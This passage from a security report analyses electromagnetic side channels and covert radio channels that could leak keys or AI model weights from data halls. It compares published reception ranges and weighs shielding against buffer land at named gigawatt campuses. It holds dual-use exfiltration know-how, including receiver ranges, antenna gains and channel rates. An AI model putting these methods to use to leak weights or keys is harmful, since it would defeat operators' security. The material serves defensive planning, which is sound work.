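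For the source in the example, with as much bandwidth as the sender can use, the limits work out as follows:

| Path | Maximum rate | Time for a 256-bit key | Time for a terabyte of weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 m, open air | 20 megabits/s | about 13 microseconds | about 5 days |
| 1 km, open air | 200 kilobits/s | about 1 millisecond | about 1.3 years |
| 1 km and a 20 dB wall | 2 kilobits/s | about 0.13 seconds | about 130 years |
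| 1 km and a 100 dB shield | 0.00002 bits/s | about 5 months | about 13 billion years |

These are theoretical maximums for a sender designed to use the channel well, as in a covert channel, and real links fall short of them. For the five months in the last row, sender and receiver would have to stay synchronised throughout with the signal far below the noise, which no practical system is likely to manage. In open air, the maximum rate does not fall to 1 kilobit per second until about 14 kilometres, but at that distance hills, trees and the curve of the Earth would usually have weakened the signal much more.

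At 1 kilobit per second, a key takes a quarter of a second to transmit and a terabyte takes about 254 years. The terabyte is about 31 billion times as large as the key. On a power-limited link, that ratio corresponds to 105 dB, slightly more than the attenuation of a shielded enclosure built to the NSA's 94-106 specification.

### Why range has no sharp edge

Reception range grows with listening time, so a boundary at 100 metres or 1 kilometre does not mark a fixed limit on reception. On a power-limited link, the amount of data a receiver can recover is proportional to the listening time divided by the square of the distance. A receiver that listens for four weeks, or 672 hours, can collect 672 times as much data as one that listens for an hour from the same place, or the same amount from 26 times as far away. In open air, a receiver 2.6 kilometres away can collect as much data in four weeks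 as one 100 metres away can in an hour.

This lets the operator express the value of patrols in decibels. If guards find any hidden receiver within a day instead of within four weeks, they cut its listening time by a factor of 28, or about 14 dB. To get the same reduction from land alone, the operator would need 5.3 times the distance. The comparison holds for a large target such as the weights, but not for a key, which may be stolen before the first patrol. It also weakens if the attacker can keep replacing lost receivers and combine what each one collected.

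Long listening also helps with accidental leaks, provided the signal repeats. When a listener lines up several recordings of the same signal and adds them, the signal grows faster than the random noise. By Kuhn's formula, N repeats improve the signal-to-noise ratio by 10 log₁₀(N) dB, so 100 repeats give 20 dB and a million give 60 dB. A computer screen is an easy target because the computer redraws the same picture many times a second.

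Reception range depends heavily on how patient and well equipped the listener is. Kuhn's proposed limit assumes that an attacker who sees nothing after averaging 32 frames will give up. If the attacker could average 1,000 frames, the gain would rise by another 15 dB, and the safe distance would grow from Kuhn's 30 metres to about 170 metres.

Exact alignment is hard because the timing crystals in computers drift. Kuhn puts the practical limit at under 1,000 frames when the listener sets the timing by hand. If the listener records everything and finds the timing afterwards, the main limits are storage and computing power. In 2005, a storage oscilloscope held 16 to 64 megabytes, enough for 10 to 100 frames. A four-week recording of a 1 MHz band would take up about 5 terabytes at two bytes per sample, which now fits on a single disk drive.

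An AI model's weights also repeat, in a sense, because a server running a trained model reads the same weights from memory again and again. But the data the weights act on changes each time, and many other operations overlap with these reads. It is an open question how well a receiver outside the building could isolate the weights by averaging. Malicious software can repeat its message on purpose. Kuhn expects his limits to cover other kinds of leak above about 5 MHz, except perhaps deliberate, carefully encoded broadcasts by such software.

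### Magnetic signals at low frequencies

The inverse-square law applies only once a radio wave has formed. Close to the source, in the near field, electric and magnetic fields behave more like those around a transformer. The near field extends roughly a sixth of a wavelength (λ/2π) from the source. At 1 GHz that is 5 centimetres, so the whole path to the fence lies beyond it. At 1 MHz it is about 48 metres, and at 100 kHz it is nearly 500 metres, which may cover all the land between a data hall and the property line.

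Around a current loop, the near field is mainly magnetic and its strength falls with the cube of the distance, according to Electronic Design's *What's The Difference Between EM Near Field And Far Field?* Increasing the distance tenfold weakens the signal by 60 dB, compared with 20 dB for an ordinary radio wave. Doubling the distance cuts the maximum data rate on a power-limited link to a sixty-fourth, compared with a quarter for an ordinary radio wave.

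Shielding is weakest against these same low-frequency magnetic signals. Gabrielson's figures for a room with a single layer of solid metal are 90 dB against radio waves at 1 GHz but only 48 dB against magnetic fields at 15 kHz. A room lined with conductive foil provides 28 dB at 10 kHz. Within the near field, moving a receiver to just under three times its original distance weakens the signal by the same 28 dB. A wide campus therefore has an advantage over a shielded room in a city against low-frequency magnetic leaks.

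Large sources and metal conductors can spoil that advantage. The cube law holds only when the source is much smaller than its distance from the receiver, but the power cables in a large hall can form loops tens of metres across, and the field falls more slowly near a large loop or a long cable. Low-frequency signals also travel well along metal. Gabrielson describes a building's power wiring as an extended antenna that can carry emissions a long way and radiate them again.

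Beyond the near field, the ground affects how quickly a signal weakens with distance. In a model for low-frequency systems, CEPT, the association of European telecommunications regulators, uses a loss of either 20 or 40 dB for each tenfold increase in distance up to a kilometre, depending on the frequency and the soil. The model uses the free-space formula for raised or airborne receivers, so a drone may not face the extra loss.

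### Distance compared with walls and shields

In open air, every wall or shield is worth a certain multiple of distance. The Air Force and Kuhn give these values for common barriers:

| Barrier | Attenuation | Equivalent to multiplying the distance by |
|---|---|---|
| Brick or cinder-block wall (U.S. Air Force) | 4 dB | 1.6 |
| Concrete-block wall, 20 cm (Kuhn) | 7 dB | 2.2 |
| Reinforced concrete wall, 8 inches (U.S. Air Force) | 12 dB | 4 |
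| Reinforced concrete, 6 inches (U.S. Air Force) | 20 dB | 10 |
| Air Force shielded room, after ageing | 50 dB | about 320 |
| Enclosure to NSA 94-106 (Kuhn) | 100 dB | 100,000 |

The two Air Force values for reinforced concrete are inconsistent, because the thicker concrete is listed as blocking less signal. The higher value may assume a steel pan under the concrete, which the manual mentions in the next sentence, about floors and ceilings. The 8 dB difference between the two values changes reception distance by a factor of 2.5.

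Other estimates for ordinary walls are lower still. Gabrielson assumes that brick, block and unreinforced concrete provide no attenuation below 300 MHz and about 5 dB above it. Kuhn cites whole-building measurements of 5 to 45 dB but recommends counting on only 5 dB. Metal blocks signals much better, but openings let them through. By Gabrielson's formula, an opening provides no attenuation once the wavelength is less than twice its width, so a signal above 150 MHz passes freely through an air intake one metre wide. Data halls need a lot of air or pipework for cooling.

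A shield also needs upkeep. The Air Force wants new shielded rooms to provide 60 dB of shielding so that they still provide 50 dB after years of wear. It requires an inspection every year and a new test every three years. Open land doesn't need these tests, but someone still has to patrol it.

In TEMPEST zoning, too, walls can substitute for land. The Air Force sets its zones 16 dB apart, so a brick wall counts for about a quarter of a zone and the 8-inch concrete wall for three quarters. Moving from 20 to 100 metres in open air adds only 14 dB of loss, so a wall has to provide slightly more protection than the land it replaces. Gabrielson also describes a fourth facility zone, Zone D, which is missing from NSTISSC's table. He places its start at the end of Zone C, at 1,300 metres or an equivalent loss, which would make it a natural match for Zone D equipment.

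Controlling more land around a site could reduce the shielding it needs. Kuhn calculates that if office equipment meets the civil limit, a shielded room needs 100 dB to protect against a receiver just outside its wall, 0.3 metres away, but only 60 dB if the nearest receiver is 30 metres away. By the same arithmetic, it would need 40 dB at 300 metres and 20 dB at 3 kilometres. The SL5 Task Force has left open whether shielded racks need the full 94-106 dB. On an isolated campus they may not, at least for accidental leaks at the frequencies Kuhn considered. Servers sold as Class A would need an extra 6 to 11 dB, because US rules let them radiate more than Class B home and office equipment.

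Each 20 dB reduction in signal strength from distance alone requires moving the boundary ten times farther out, which multiplies the enclosed area by about a hundred. Moving it from 10 to 100 metres gives the first 20 dB, but the next 20 dB requires a boundary at 1 kilometre, and the 20 dB after that requires one at 10 kilometres. Land therefore quickly becomes an expensive way to weaken the signal, and a modest shield combined with a few hundred metres of land is likely to cost less than relying on either one alone.

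Distance protects less against signals carried along a cable than against signals radiated through the air. The Air Force normally requires staff to separate sensitive machines from outgoing metal lines unless those lines run more than 1,000 or 2,000 metres, depending on the case, before leaving the inspectable space. Its widest zone for radiated signals begins at 100 metres. Optical fibre is exempt from the separation rule because it does not conduct electrical signals.

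### Thousands of machines at once

A hall full of servers can hide a signal or strengthen it, depending on whether the machines' emissions are synchronized. If their timing is unrelated, their powers add, so in open air the combined signal from 100 equal machines reaches ten times as far as the signal from one. Kuhn explains that if the waves line up exactly, their voltages add instead, so two equal sources give four times the power of one. A hundred would give 10,000 times the power and 100 times the range.

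Ordinary workloads are closer to the unrelated case. The ITU notes that many distant sources of similar strength add up to something close to pure random noise. If one server in a hall of 10,000 is sending out data and each of the others emits as much power in the same band, the signal is 40 dB weaker than the combined noise of the other servers. Moving closer strengthens the signal and the noise equally, so it does not help until the listener can tell one part of the hall from another. From 1 kilometre away, Kuhn's 16 dBi antenna would take in a strip more than 500 metres wide, probably the entire hall.

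This crowd noise protects large secrets much better than small ones. The lone server in this example could still send up to about 144 bits per second over a 1 MHz band, by Shannon's formula. At that rate, a terabyte would take more than 1,700 years to send, but a 256-bit key would take less than two seconds.

An attacker who controls many machines can overcome the noise. If 100 of the 10,000 servers sent the same signal in perfect alignment, their combined power would roughly equal the noise of the other 9,900. Alignment is difficult at 1 GHz, where the wavelength is 30 centimetres and the waves reinforce one another only in certain directions. It is easier at 100 kHz, where the wavelength is 3 kilometres, much larger than the hall. But if the signal is magnetic and the listener is in the near field, the field weakens with the cube of distance, so 10,000 times the power extends the range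 less than fivefold, compared with a hundredfold in the far field.

US officials seem to have relied on size for protection. Gabrielson reports that, under the rules in force when he wrote, facilities in the continental United States with an average load above 100 kilovolt-amperes did not need TEMPEST countermeasures, regardless of what a vulnerability assessment found. This exemption is broader than the one for power-line filters in NSTISSC's guidance. He gives no reason for the threshold, which dates from a time when a large load usually meant many unrelated machines rather than one synchronized training job.

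There appears to be no public measurement of how the emissions of a full AI hall add up outside its walls. Even for ordinary buildings, ITU says it lacks enough data to describe typical levels of random man-made noise indoors, and the few European measurements it publishes date from 2005 to 2007. A campus operator is well placed to measure these emissions. Its engineers could record the spectrum at the fence with a hall idle, under mixed work and during a large synchronized job, then check how much a known test signal from one rack, and then from many, stands out from the other emissions.

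## How far away experiments have received signals

NSA said that signals from electromechanical cipher machines could be received half a mile (about 800 metres) away or more. The longest range measured in the public experiments on modern computers described below is 137 metres, and many of the tests went no farther than 10 metres.

Most of the experiments test covert channels. Researchers run their own software on a computer to send data, then carry a receiver away until the data no longer arrives intact. A few experiments record only what a machine leaks by accident. University groups did most of this work, usually with one computer and an inexpensive receiver.

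### Short-range radio

Mordechai Guri's laboratory at Ben-Gurion University in Israel produced many of the short-range results. In *RAMBO*, Guri (2024) picked up radio signals from the memory of three desktop PCs with a software radio, a receiver that leaves most of the signal processing to a computer. He received 1,000 bits per second at 3 metres, with 2 to 4 percent of the bits wrong, and 100 bits per second at 7 metres. The test went no farther than 7 metres, where the slower link still made no errors with any of the PCs. Sending a 4,096-bit encryption key at the slower speed takes about 42 seconds.

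*COVID-bit* (Guri, 2022) reports receiving signals radiated by power supplies at 2 metres or more, at up to 1,000 bits per second, using a phone or laptop with a one-dollar antenna. These signals are below 60 kHz, where the near field extends at least 800 metres, so they should fade with the cube of distance.

In two other tests from the same laboratory, SATAn used disk-drive cables and reached about a metre, and AIR-FI used memory emissions in the Wi-Fi band and reached several metres. *TEMPEST-LoRa* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compares earlier covert channels and lists AIR-FI at 1 to 16 bits per second. It lists a range of 7 to 22 metres for *AirHopper* (2014), which used a video cable as the source and a phone's FM radio as the receiver. A phone just outside the 20-metre zone boundary could therefore already receive data in 2014, at 100 to 480 bits per second.

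The fastest channel in the comparison, BitJabber, carried 100 to 300 kilobits per second from computer memory, but only within 3 metres. Sending a terabyte of weights would take about ten months even at the top rate. If that rate fell with the square of distance, the link would carry about 270 bits per second at 100 metres.

### Radio beyond 20 metres

Shen, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *When LoRa Meets EMR*, received signals from much farther away by accepting very low data rates. They tested outdoors, using a portable software radio and a short whip antenna to receive signals from computer memory, and counted a distance only if at least 90 percent of messages arrived. Signals from their best machine reached 72.5 metres at 14 bits per second and 137 metres at 1.25 bits per second. Signals from two laptops reached 95 and 73.5 metres at the slowest rate. An older method reached at most 8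 metres with the same kind of antenna.

At 1.25 bits per second, receiving a 256-bit key takes about three and a half minutes, and receiving a terabyte would take about 200,000 years. A receiver left in place for four weeks would collect about 380 kilobytes, enough for thousands of keys or a few source code files.

The data rate fell faster with distance than the inverse-square law predicts. Going from 72.5 to 137 metres should have cut it to a little over a quarter, but Shen and colleagues had to cut it to about an eleventh. That is a loss of 38 dB for each tenfold increase in distance, and the two laptops give 39 and 40 dB. Radio engineers expect about 40 dB when both antennas are close to flat ground, because the reflection from the ground partly cancels the direct wave. Some of the steeper drop may instead come from the way this link trades speed for range. If the ground is the main cause,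 open fields protect a campus better than the inverse-square law suggests, as long as the receiver stays near the ground.

In another test, the signal passed through a building's reinforced concrete walls. The group put a laptop inside and placed five receivers 30 to 120 metres away. Three lost no messages at 1.25 bits per second. The receiver at 117 metres lost 11 percent, and the one at 120 metres, with trees in the way, lost 53 percent. The group also gives a range of 250 metres for a server, but extrapolated that figure from measurements in an office with a clear path of about 15 metres.

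Sun and colleagues used video cables as the source and an ordinary LoRa gateway as the receiver. LoRa is a long-range, low-power radio system for sensors, and gateways are the base stations that collect their readings. On an outdoor playground, the gateway picked up messages from 87.5 metres away. A software radio with a slightly better antenna picked them up from 112 metres with one type of cable and 132 metres with another.

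These maximum distances are for very short messages. The cable repeatedly sent the same 24 bits, and the group recorded the farthest point at which a message still arrived correctly. The fastest setting reached only 53 metres, so the published top speed of 21.6 kilobits per second does not apply at 87.5 metres. LoRa's nominal speed at the setting that reached farthest is about 1 to 2 kilobits per second. In an indoor test with that setting, reception became much less reliable once messages exceeded 40 bits.

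The gateway matters more to a perimeter than the distance. Sun and colleagues point out that other people already run such gateways around the world and that an attacker might be able to use them. A farm near a campus could have one for its soil or livestock sensors. The attacker would not have to visit the site, and guards searching for suspicious equipment would find a legitimate device.

The group also measured the signal 15 metres from the computer, behind an exterior concrete wall 30 centimetres thick. It was 8 to 16 dB stronger than the weakest signal the receivers had decoded elsewhere. That margin would extend reception to somewhere between 40 and 95 metres from the computer, assuming open air beyond the wall and the inverse-square law. At 10 metres, behind two interior concrete walls, the signal was barely stronger than the weakest one decoded.

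The best evidence on accidental leaks comes from computer screens. van Eck (1985) published the first open study of eavesdropping on displays, which then used cathode-ray tubes. According to *AirHopper*, he reconstructed the picture with a modified television set. *Eavesdropping a (Ultra-)High-Definition Video Display from an 80 Meter Distance* (2020) reports the same result for modern displays on HDMI cables, in an urban setting, with off-the-shelf equipment and no prior knowledge of the displays. In *Pre-Characterization of Electromagnetic Side-Channel Leakage Using Publicly Available Information* (2026), an ordinary television antenna was enough to read a simulated voting-machine screen from the next room, through a masonry wall.

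Screens are easy targets because their picture repeats. AI servers normally run without screens, so the display results apply more to the offices and control rooms on a campus than to its data halls.

### Magnetic fields, sound and light

Low-frequency magnetic fields pass through walls and thin shields but fade quickly with distance. Shen and colleagues give a range of 1 to 1.5 metres for ODINI, a magnetic covert channel that can escape from a Faraday cage, a metal enclosure that blocks radio. In *Turning GPU into an FM Radio*, Xiao, Feng and Han (2026) received 133 bits per second from the power cable of a graphics processing unit (GPU), the most common kind of AI accelerator, but no farther than 35 centimetres away. Their test worked through several kinds of wall and from inside a Faraday cage, which contradicts Shen and colleagues' statement that the magnetic channel needs a line of sight.

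Under the cube law, extending the range from 35 centimetres to 20 metres would take a field almost 190,000 times as strong. A gigawatt campus could hold that many accelerators, but they are hundreds of metres apart and would all have to switch in step. Near the hall, the field from such a large source would also fall more slowly than the cube law predicts. The single-GPU result therefore gives little guidance about a synchronized hall.

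Shen and colleagues cite a range of 20 metres for sound near the upper limit of hearing, which some people, especially the young, can still hear. Sound can bend around obstacles, so it depends less on a clear line of sight than light does, but solid walls weaken it. Air also absorbs these high frequencies at very roughly half a decibel per metre, which adds about 50 dB of loss over 100 metres. Fan noise at lower frequencies carries farther, but in a data hall the noise from one machine's fans mixes with noise from thousands of others. A receiver inside the fence is the greater acoustic risk. *SmartAttack* (2025) studied a smartwatch, which a member of staff might wear to work.

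Light needs a line of sight to the receiver or a surface that reflects it there. Guri lists keyboards, routers, hard drives and screens among the sources that researchers have used, with cameras or light sensors as receivers, and describes the distances as long. The size of the lens and the view affect the range more than the strength of the source does. A windowless wall blocks the light at any distance, so a campus has little reason to buy land to keep optical receivers away.

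### Neural networks read from accelerators

Several groups have tried to learn about a neural network from the emissions of the chip that runs it, with no malicious software on the machine. The network's architecture (the number, type and size of its layers) is easier to recover than its weights.

At close range, researchers have recovered both the architecture and the weights of neural networks. Maia and Xiao (2021), in *Can one hear the shape of a neural network?*, recovered the architecture with a three-dollar magnetic sensor on a GPU's power cable. *BarraCUDA* (2023) reports recovering weights from the emissions of a small GPU of the kind built into cameras and robots. Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues (2026), in *Kraken*, extended this to Tensor Cores, the circuits that do most of the arithmetic in large models. They targeted a two-layer network on a small GPU module and held a probe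 just above the bare chip.

The *Kraken* method relies on a network using each weight many times, so that many measurements hold information about the same weight. It also assumes that the attacker knows the inputs. A user of a public chatbot knows at least the inputs he typed, but someone listening to a private training run does not know the inputs. In an exploratory test at a greater distance, Horvath and colleagues also detected leakage through glass from 1 metre away while an RTX 4090, a consumer GPU, ran a language model. The test was a proof of concept and fell far short of copying the model.

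Xiao, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Peering Inside the Black-Box*, recovered model architectures from five consumer GPUs several metres away, using an antenna that fits in a backpack. At 5 metres, their system identified layers with about 87 percent accuracy and estimated the layers' settings with about 82 percent. At 7 metres, layer accuracy fell to 42 percent, although the extra distance weakens the signal by only about 3 dB. The researchers give 6 metres as the working range. Wood, glass and concrete walls made little difference, but a Wi-Fi access point a metre from the computer cut accuracy by 8 to 9 percent.

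By the inverse-square law, extending the 6-metre range to 20 metres would take 10 dB more signal, and to 100 metres, 24 dB more. A dish antenna can supply roughly that much gain at 5 GHz, the frequency the group used. However, the group reports only that the attack worked from more than 10 metres in a preliminary test with a dish.

The system also works best on familiar GPUs and layer designs. Its accuracy in identifying layers averaged about 70 percent when the researchers trained it on one generation of GPU and tested it on another, and it struggles with unusual layer designs. A foreign intelligence service could buy the right GPU to practise on, but it would most want to learn a frontier developer's novel designs, which the system handles worst. For models split across several GPUs, as large language models usually are, the researchers suggest using several antennas but have not yet tested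 this.

A GPU can also be the source of a covert channel. In the study of GPU magnetic fields, Xiao and colleagues switched to the GPU's radio emissions and used a directional antenna to receive them from 14 metres away. They received the same 133 bits per second, with fewer than 1 percent of the bits wrong. They note that shielding can block the radio version.

### The results against the zone boundaries

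The table compares the main results with the 20-metre and 100-metre boundaries in NSTISSC's zone table. "Covert" means researchers controlled the source, and "accidental" means they only listened.

| Source and study | Receiver and conditions | Farthest result | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPU power cable, covert, magnetic (Xiao and colleagues, 2026) | Magnetic sensor, also through walls | 35 cm at 133 bits/s | Under 20 m |
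| GPU running a language model, accidental (Horvath and colleagues, 2026) | Radio receiver, through glass | 1 m, some leakage | Under 20 m |
| Power supply, covert (Guri, 2022) | Phone or laptop | 2 m or more, up to 1,000 bits/s | Under 20 m |
| GPU, accidental (Xiao and colleagues, 2026) | Antenna in a backpack | 6 m, architecture only | Under 20 m |
| PC memory, covert (Guri, 2024) | Software radio, indoors | 7 m at 100 bits/s | Under 20 m |
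| GPU, covert, radio (Xiao and colleagues, 2026) | Directional antenna | 14 m at 133 bits/s | Under 20 m |
| Display, accidental (*Eavesdropping a (Ultra-)High-Definition Video Display*, 2020) | Off-the-shelf equipment, urban | 80 m, screen image | 20 to 100 m |
| Video cable, covert (Sun and colleagues, 2025) | Commercial LoRa gateway, outdoors | 87.5 m, 24-bit messages | 20 to 100 m |
| Laptop memory, covert (Shen and colleagues, 2021) | Whip antenna, source in a concrete building | 117 m at 1.25 bits/s, 11% lost | Over 100 m |
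| Video cable, covert (Sun and colleagues, 2025) | Software radio, outdoors | 132 m, short messages | Over 100 m |
| PC memory, covert (Shen and colleagues, 2021) | Whip antenna, outdoors | 137 m at 1.25 bits/s | Over 100 m |

The results for unintentional signals fit the official zones fairly well. The Air Force expected emanations from ordinary commercial equipment to be usable at 20 to 100 metres, and the display test reached 80 metres. Hobbyist receivers have picked up covert channels beyond the last boundary, at 100 metres, but only at data rates suited to keys and passwords. So 100 metres of open land cannot protect a key on a machine that an attacker already controls. NSTISSC wrote the zone table for unintentional signals, so the covert-channel results do not show that it is wrong.

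### Why the published maximums are not limits

Several of the maximum distances reflect the limits of the test site or the budget. Guri stopped at 7 metres, where the link was still error-free. Sun and colleagues' indoor tests stopped at 40 metres because they had reached the end of the office. The groups that received signals at long range used antennas with gains of only 2 to 6 dBi, and their sessions were short compared with the weeks an intelligence service could wait.

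A better antenna alone would extend the range. Kuhn's 16 dBi antenna group, which fits inside a vehicle, would give Shen and colleagues' receiver about 14 dB more signal than the whip antenna did, if it performed as well at the memory's frequency. That would increase the distance from 137 metres to about 670 under the inverse-square law, or to about 320 if the signal weakened as steeply as it did in Shen and colleagues' outdoor measurements. In either case, the receiver could be well outside a 100-metre zone and still collect a key in a few minutes.

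Shen and colleagues also suggest that directional antennas and low-noise amplifiers could add 22 to 70 dB. The upper figure is too generous as an estimate of range, because an amplifier strengthens the noise along with the signal. It helps only to the extent that the receiver's own circuits were adding noise. Most of the improvement would have to come from the antenna or longer listening.

Shielding results vary with the speed of the channel. In Guri's test, copper foil blocked the signal from a PC's memory. Shen and colleagues put a server in an aluminium-foil cage that weakened the signal by about 70 dB, and still received more than 8.6 bits per second at five of twelve test points in the surrounding rooms and hall. The rate dropped substantially at four others, and nothing arrived at the remaining three. When they simulated weaker signals by adding noise to a recording, their best machine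 tolerated 78 dB of attenuation. An enclosure built to NSA's 94-106 specification would weaken the signal by 22 dB more than that, and distance beyond the enclosure would weaken it further.

### What an AI hall changes

Metal racks and a metal-clad building should make reception harder than it was in these offices and playgrounds. But a server's metal case protects less than it appears to. Shen and colleagues estimated a longer range for a server in an aluminium case than for a desktop in a plastic one. The server also had twice as many memory channels as the other machines, all of which the test software used, so its stronger signal may have outweighed the case's shielding. AI servers are larger than the one they tested.

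Interference from other machines is the other likely obstacle, and there is little evidence about it. Shen and colleagues ran their laptop in a library computer room while up to 40 identical desktops wrote to memory at the same frequency, and more than 95 percent of messages still arrived. But a hall of 10,000 such machines would produce 24 dB more combined noise than 40 do. If the receiver was close to the laptop, as it was in the group's attenuation tests, the laptop's signal was also stronger relative to the desktops' than it would be at a fence, which is about equally far from every machine in the hall.

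*A Quantitative Approach to Eavesdrop Video Display Systems*, by De Meulemeester, Scheers and Vandenbosch, examines accidental leaks from identical displays standing side by side and describes a method for reconstructing the picture from their mixed signals. Identical machines therefore don't automatically protect one another. However, signals from displays are easier to separate than those from servers processing changing data, because displays have regular timing.

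Heavy computer use also hinders a covert sender. Shen and colleagues' software sent 14 bits per second on a lightly loaded computer, 6 on a fully loaded one and 1.25 on an overloaded one. Guri expects that heavy memory use by other programs could interrupt his signal. Operators try to keep AI servers busy, so the slower rates are more relevant unless the attacker also controls the main workload.

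Results from consumer GPUs may not apply to the accelerators in AI halls. Consumer cards have separate memory chips spread across the circuit board, while data center accelerators keep their fastest memory inside the chip package, where the connections are much shorter and probably radiate less. But each accelerator draws more power, and a training job can make thousands of them change activity together.

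An operator who measures at the fence could also miss a covert signal. In Shen and colleagues' tests, two detectors that did not know what message pattern to expect worked reliably only when the signal had lost less than 12 to 18 dB, while the intended receiver could tolerate a loss of up to 78 dB. Detecting nothing at the property line would suggest that there are no strong accidental leaks, but it would not rule out a slow covert channel.

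None of these experiments took place at a working AI hall, and no one appears to have published a test of one from outside its fence. The nearest substitutes are tests of one server in an office, 40 desktops in a library and single consumer GPUs. A test at a real campus could find a range much shorter than 137 metres, because of the metal and the noise, or much longer, because of better antennas and synchronized machines. An operator who bases a stand-off distance on the academic record is therefore extrapolating from a single computer to a building with tens of thousands of accelerators.

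## Stand-off distance on real gigawatt campuses

A receiver with a range of several hundred metres would work from outside the perimeter at some campuses but not others. Developers usually announce a campus's acreage, which is a poor guide to how close an outsider can get.

### Acreage, property line, fence and road

Neither the property line nor the fence fixes a hall's stand-off distance, which runs to the nearest place that outsiders can use.

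If a company owns 300 metres of woodland beyond its fence but never patrols it, anyone can walk up to the fence, so the woodland adds no stand-off distance. A public road across the property has the same effect.

A site's stand-off distance is the shortest distance from the hall to the site boundary. Suppose a square hall, 500 metres on a side, has a kilometre of company land on three sides but only 100 metres on the fourth, where a road passes. The site covers about 990 acres, but its stand-off distance is only 100 metres. The same acreage spread evenly around the hall would keep outsiders about 820 metres away, which would weaken a radio signal by a further 18 dB in open air.

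### How much land a buffer takes

A buffer of width d around a square hall with sides of length s has an area of 4sd + πd². The first term is the four strips along the walls, and the second is the four rounded corners, which together make a full circle. For the 500-metre hall, which itself covers 62 acres, the formula gives:

| Buffer on every side | Buffer land | Signal compared with 100 m |
|---|---|---|
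| 20 m | 10 acres | +14 dB |
| 100 m | 57 acres | 0 dB |
| 500 m | 441 acres | −14 dB |
| 1 km | 1,270 acres | −20 dB |
| 10 km | 82,600 acres | −40 dB |

Extending the stand-off distance from 100 metres to 1 kilometre adds 20 dB of attenuation but takes about 22 times the land. For a very small building, it would take nearly 100 times. The increase is smaller for a large hall because, at short distances, most of the buffer lies along its walls, where the area grows only in proportion to the buffer's width. This effect weakens with distance, so the next 20 dB multiplies the land by a further 65. Real parcels also have square corners, which raises the 1-kilometre figure to about 1,480 acres.

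As the buffer widens, the boundary that guards patrol grows more slowly than the area it encloses. It lengthens from 2.6 kilometres with a 100-metre buffer to 8.3 kilometres with a 1-kilometre buffer.

An operator can also gain distance by placing racks in the middle of the hall, 250 metres from each wall. With a 100-metre buffer, a rack there is 350 metres from the nearest outsider, and its signal arrives 11 dB weaker than that of a rack against the wall. For the racks in the middle, this is equivalent to buying another 211 acres. With a 1-kilometre buffer, moving a rack from the wall to the middle weakens the signal by only 2 dB.

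### Land or shielding

At an assumed price of $10,000 an acre for farmland, widening the buffer from 100 metres to 1 kilometre would cost about $12 million. The Texas Department of Licensing and Regulation's *Architectural Barriers Project Details Page* (2024) lists an estimated cost of $292 million for the first hall at OpenAI's Stargate campus in Abilene, a one-storey building of about 480,000 square feet. At that rate, roughly $610 a square foot, the 500-metre hall would cost about $1.6 billion, and the extra land would add less than 1 percent.

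There appears to be no public price for shielding a building of this size. A shield that gave the same 20 dB would be cheaper than buying the land only if it cost less than about $4.50 per square foot of floor, or about $22.50 if land cost $50,000 an acre. These figures leave out the upkeep of the shielding and the extra patrols that a wider boundary needs.

Land becomes a major cost beyond the first kilometre. At $10,000 an acre, the land between 1 and 10 kilometres would cost more than $800 million, about half as much as the hall. Long before buying all of it, the operator would encounter owners who refuse to sell.

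Some neighboring owners would be glad to sell. Floodlight's *Planned Texas data centers could emit more greenhouse gases than many countries* (2026) reports that a rancher beside the Abilene campus said she had put her house on the market and received no offers. An operator that bought such properties would gain stand-off distance where it has the least.

### The campuses in late 2026

The research group Epoch AI tracks 99 AI data centers through satellite images and permits. It estimated in late November that only two had computing equipment that draws more than a gigawatt by itself: SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, at 1,246 megawatts, and the New Carlisle site that Amazon runs for Anthropic, at 1,037. Abilene was third at 824 megawatts, but cooling and other overheads add 20 to 50 percent, which brings its total capacity to about a gigawatt or more.

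These power figures may not describe a single fenced site. Epoch AI counts buildings as one data center if they share an owner or operator and, as a rule of thumb, are within 10 kilometres of each other. Public roads and other people's land could lie between the buildings.

Epoch AI's *Methodology* names power, computing capacity and capital cost as the main quantities it estimates, not the distance from a hall to the boundary. However, Epoch AI has separately measured the area of three campuses, and area puts an upper limit on stand-off distance. An even buffer is widest when the site and the group of buildings are both circles with the same centre. If the site has area A and the buildings cover area B, the limit is:

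d = √(A/π) − √(B/π)

No other arrangement of the same buildings on the same land can keep outsiders farther from all of them. The distances in the table are therefore best-case estimates, and actual distances are probably much shorter.

| Campus | Computing equipment | Site area | Upper limit on stand-off (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 1, Memphis | under 636 MW | 0.39 km² (96 acres) | 200 m |
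| Stargate, Abilene | 824 MW | 3.5 km² (865 acres) | 720 m |
| Meta Hyperion, Louisiana | under 636 MW | 11 km² (2,700 acres) | 800 m |

At these limits, a signal would be 6 dB weaker at Colossus 1, 17 dB weaker at Abilene and 18 dB weaker at Hyperion than at the 100-metre boundary of the widest official zone. An antenna small enough for a vehicle might extend the longest published covert-channel range to between 320 and 670 metres. Colossus 1 is too small to keep such a receiver out of range by distance alone. Abilene and Hyperion have enough land only if their halls are close to the ideal position.

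Meta's construction partner describes **Hyperion** as 5 miles long and 1 mile wide, with some land cut out along the western edge. No rack can be more than half a mile (about 800 metres) from the nearer long side. A rack at the centre of a circular site of the same area would be nearly 1,900 metres from the edge, so the long, narrow shape reduces attenuation over distance by about 7 dB.

**Abilene** has the most public records. According to Floodlight, the campus's gas-fired power plant is roughly 500 yards (about 460 metres) from the rancher's house. The stand-off distance should instead be measured from a data hall to the edge of the ranch. It could be longer or shorter than 460 metres, because the halls may be farther away than the plant, but the ranch land begins closer than the house.

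Floodlight also puts the Abilene campus at 1,100 acres, compared with Epoch AI's 865. The higher figure may include land for newer buildings. A campus usually grows by filling its edges, so more land does not necessarily mean more stand-off distance. Texas Department of Licensing and Regulation's *Architectural Barriers Project Details Page* (2025) records a ninth data center on the south side of the developed site, 50% larger than the first and due for completion in April 2027. Its address is on FM 2404, a public rural road. If the new hall is closer to the road than the others, it will have the shortest stand-off distance on the campus, and the operator would do better to keep the most sensitive work elsewhere. A single hall of the original size at the centre of a circular 865-acre site could be about 940 metres from the boundary.

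Abilene also has more than one major occupant. Baxtel's industry directory entry *Lancium* mentions a second gas plant planned for Microsoft's buildings there. For a company in one hall, the nearest outsider may be another company's contractor working inside the same outer boundary.

**Colossus 1** has the least room. Its main building covers about 785,000 square feet on a 96-acre site. The 96 acres include the adjacent substations, which may not be on the same property, so the company's own land could be smaller.

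Epoch AI's satellite method can also underestimate how much land a company controls. Its researchers traced the edge of cleared ground, not the legal boundary, so they would have missed any uncleared woodland that a company owns as a buffer.

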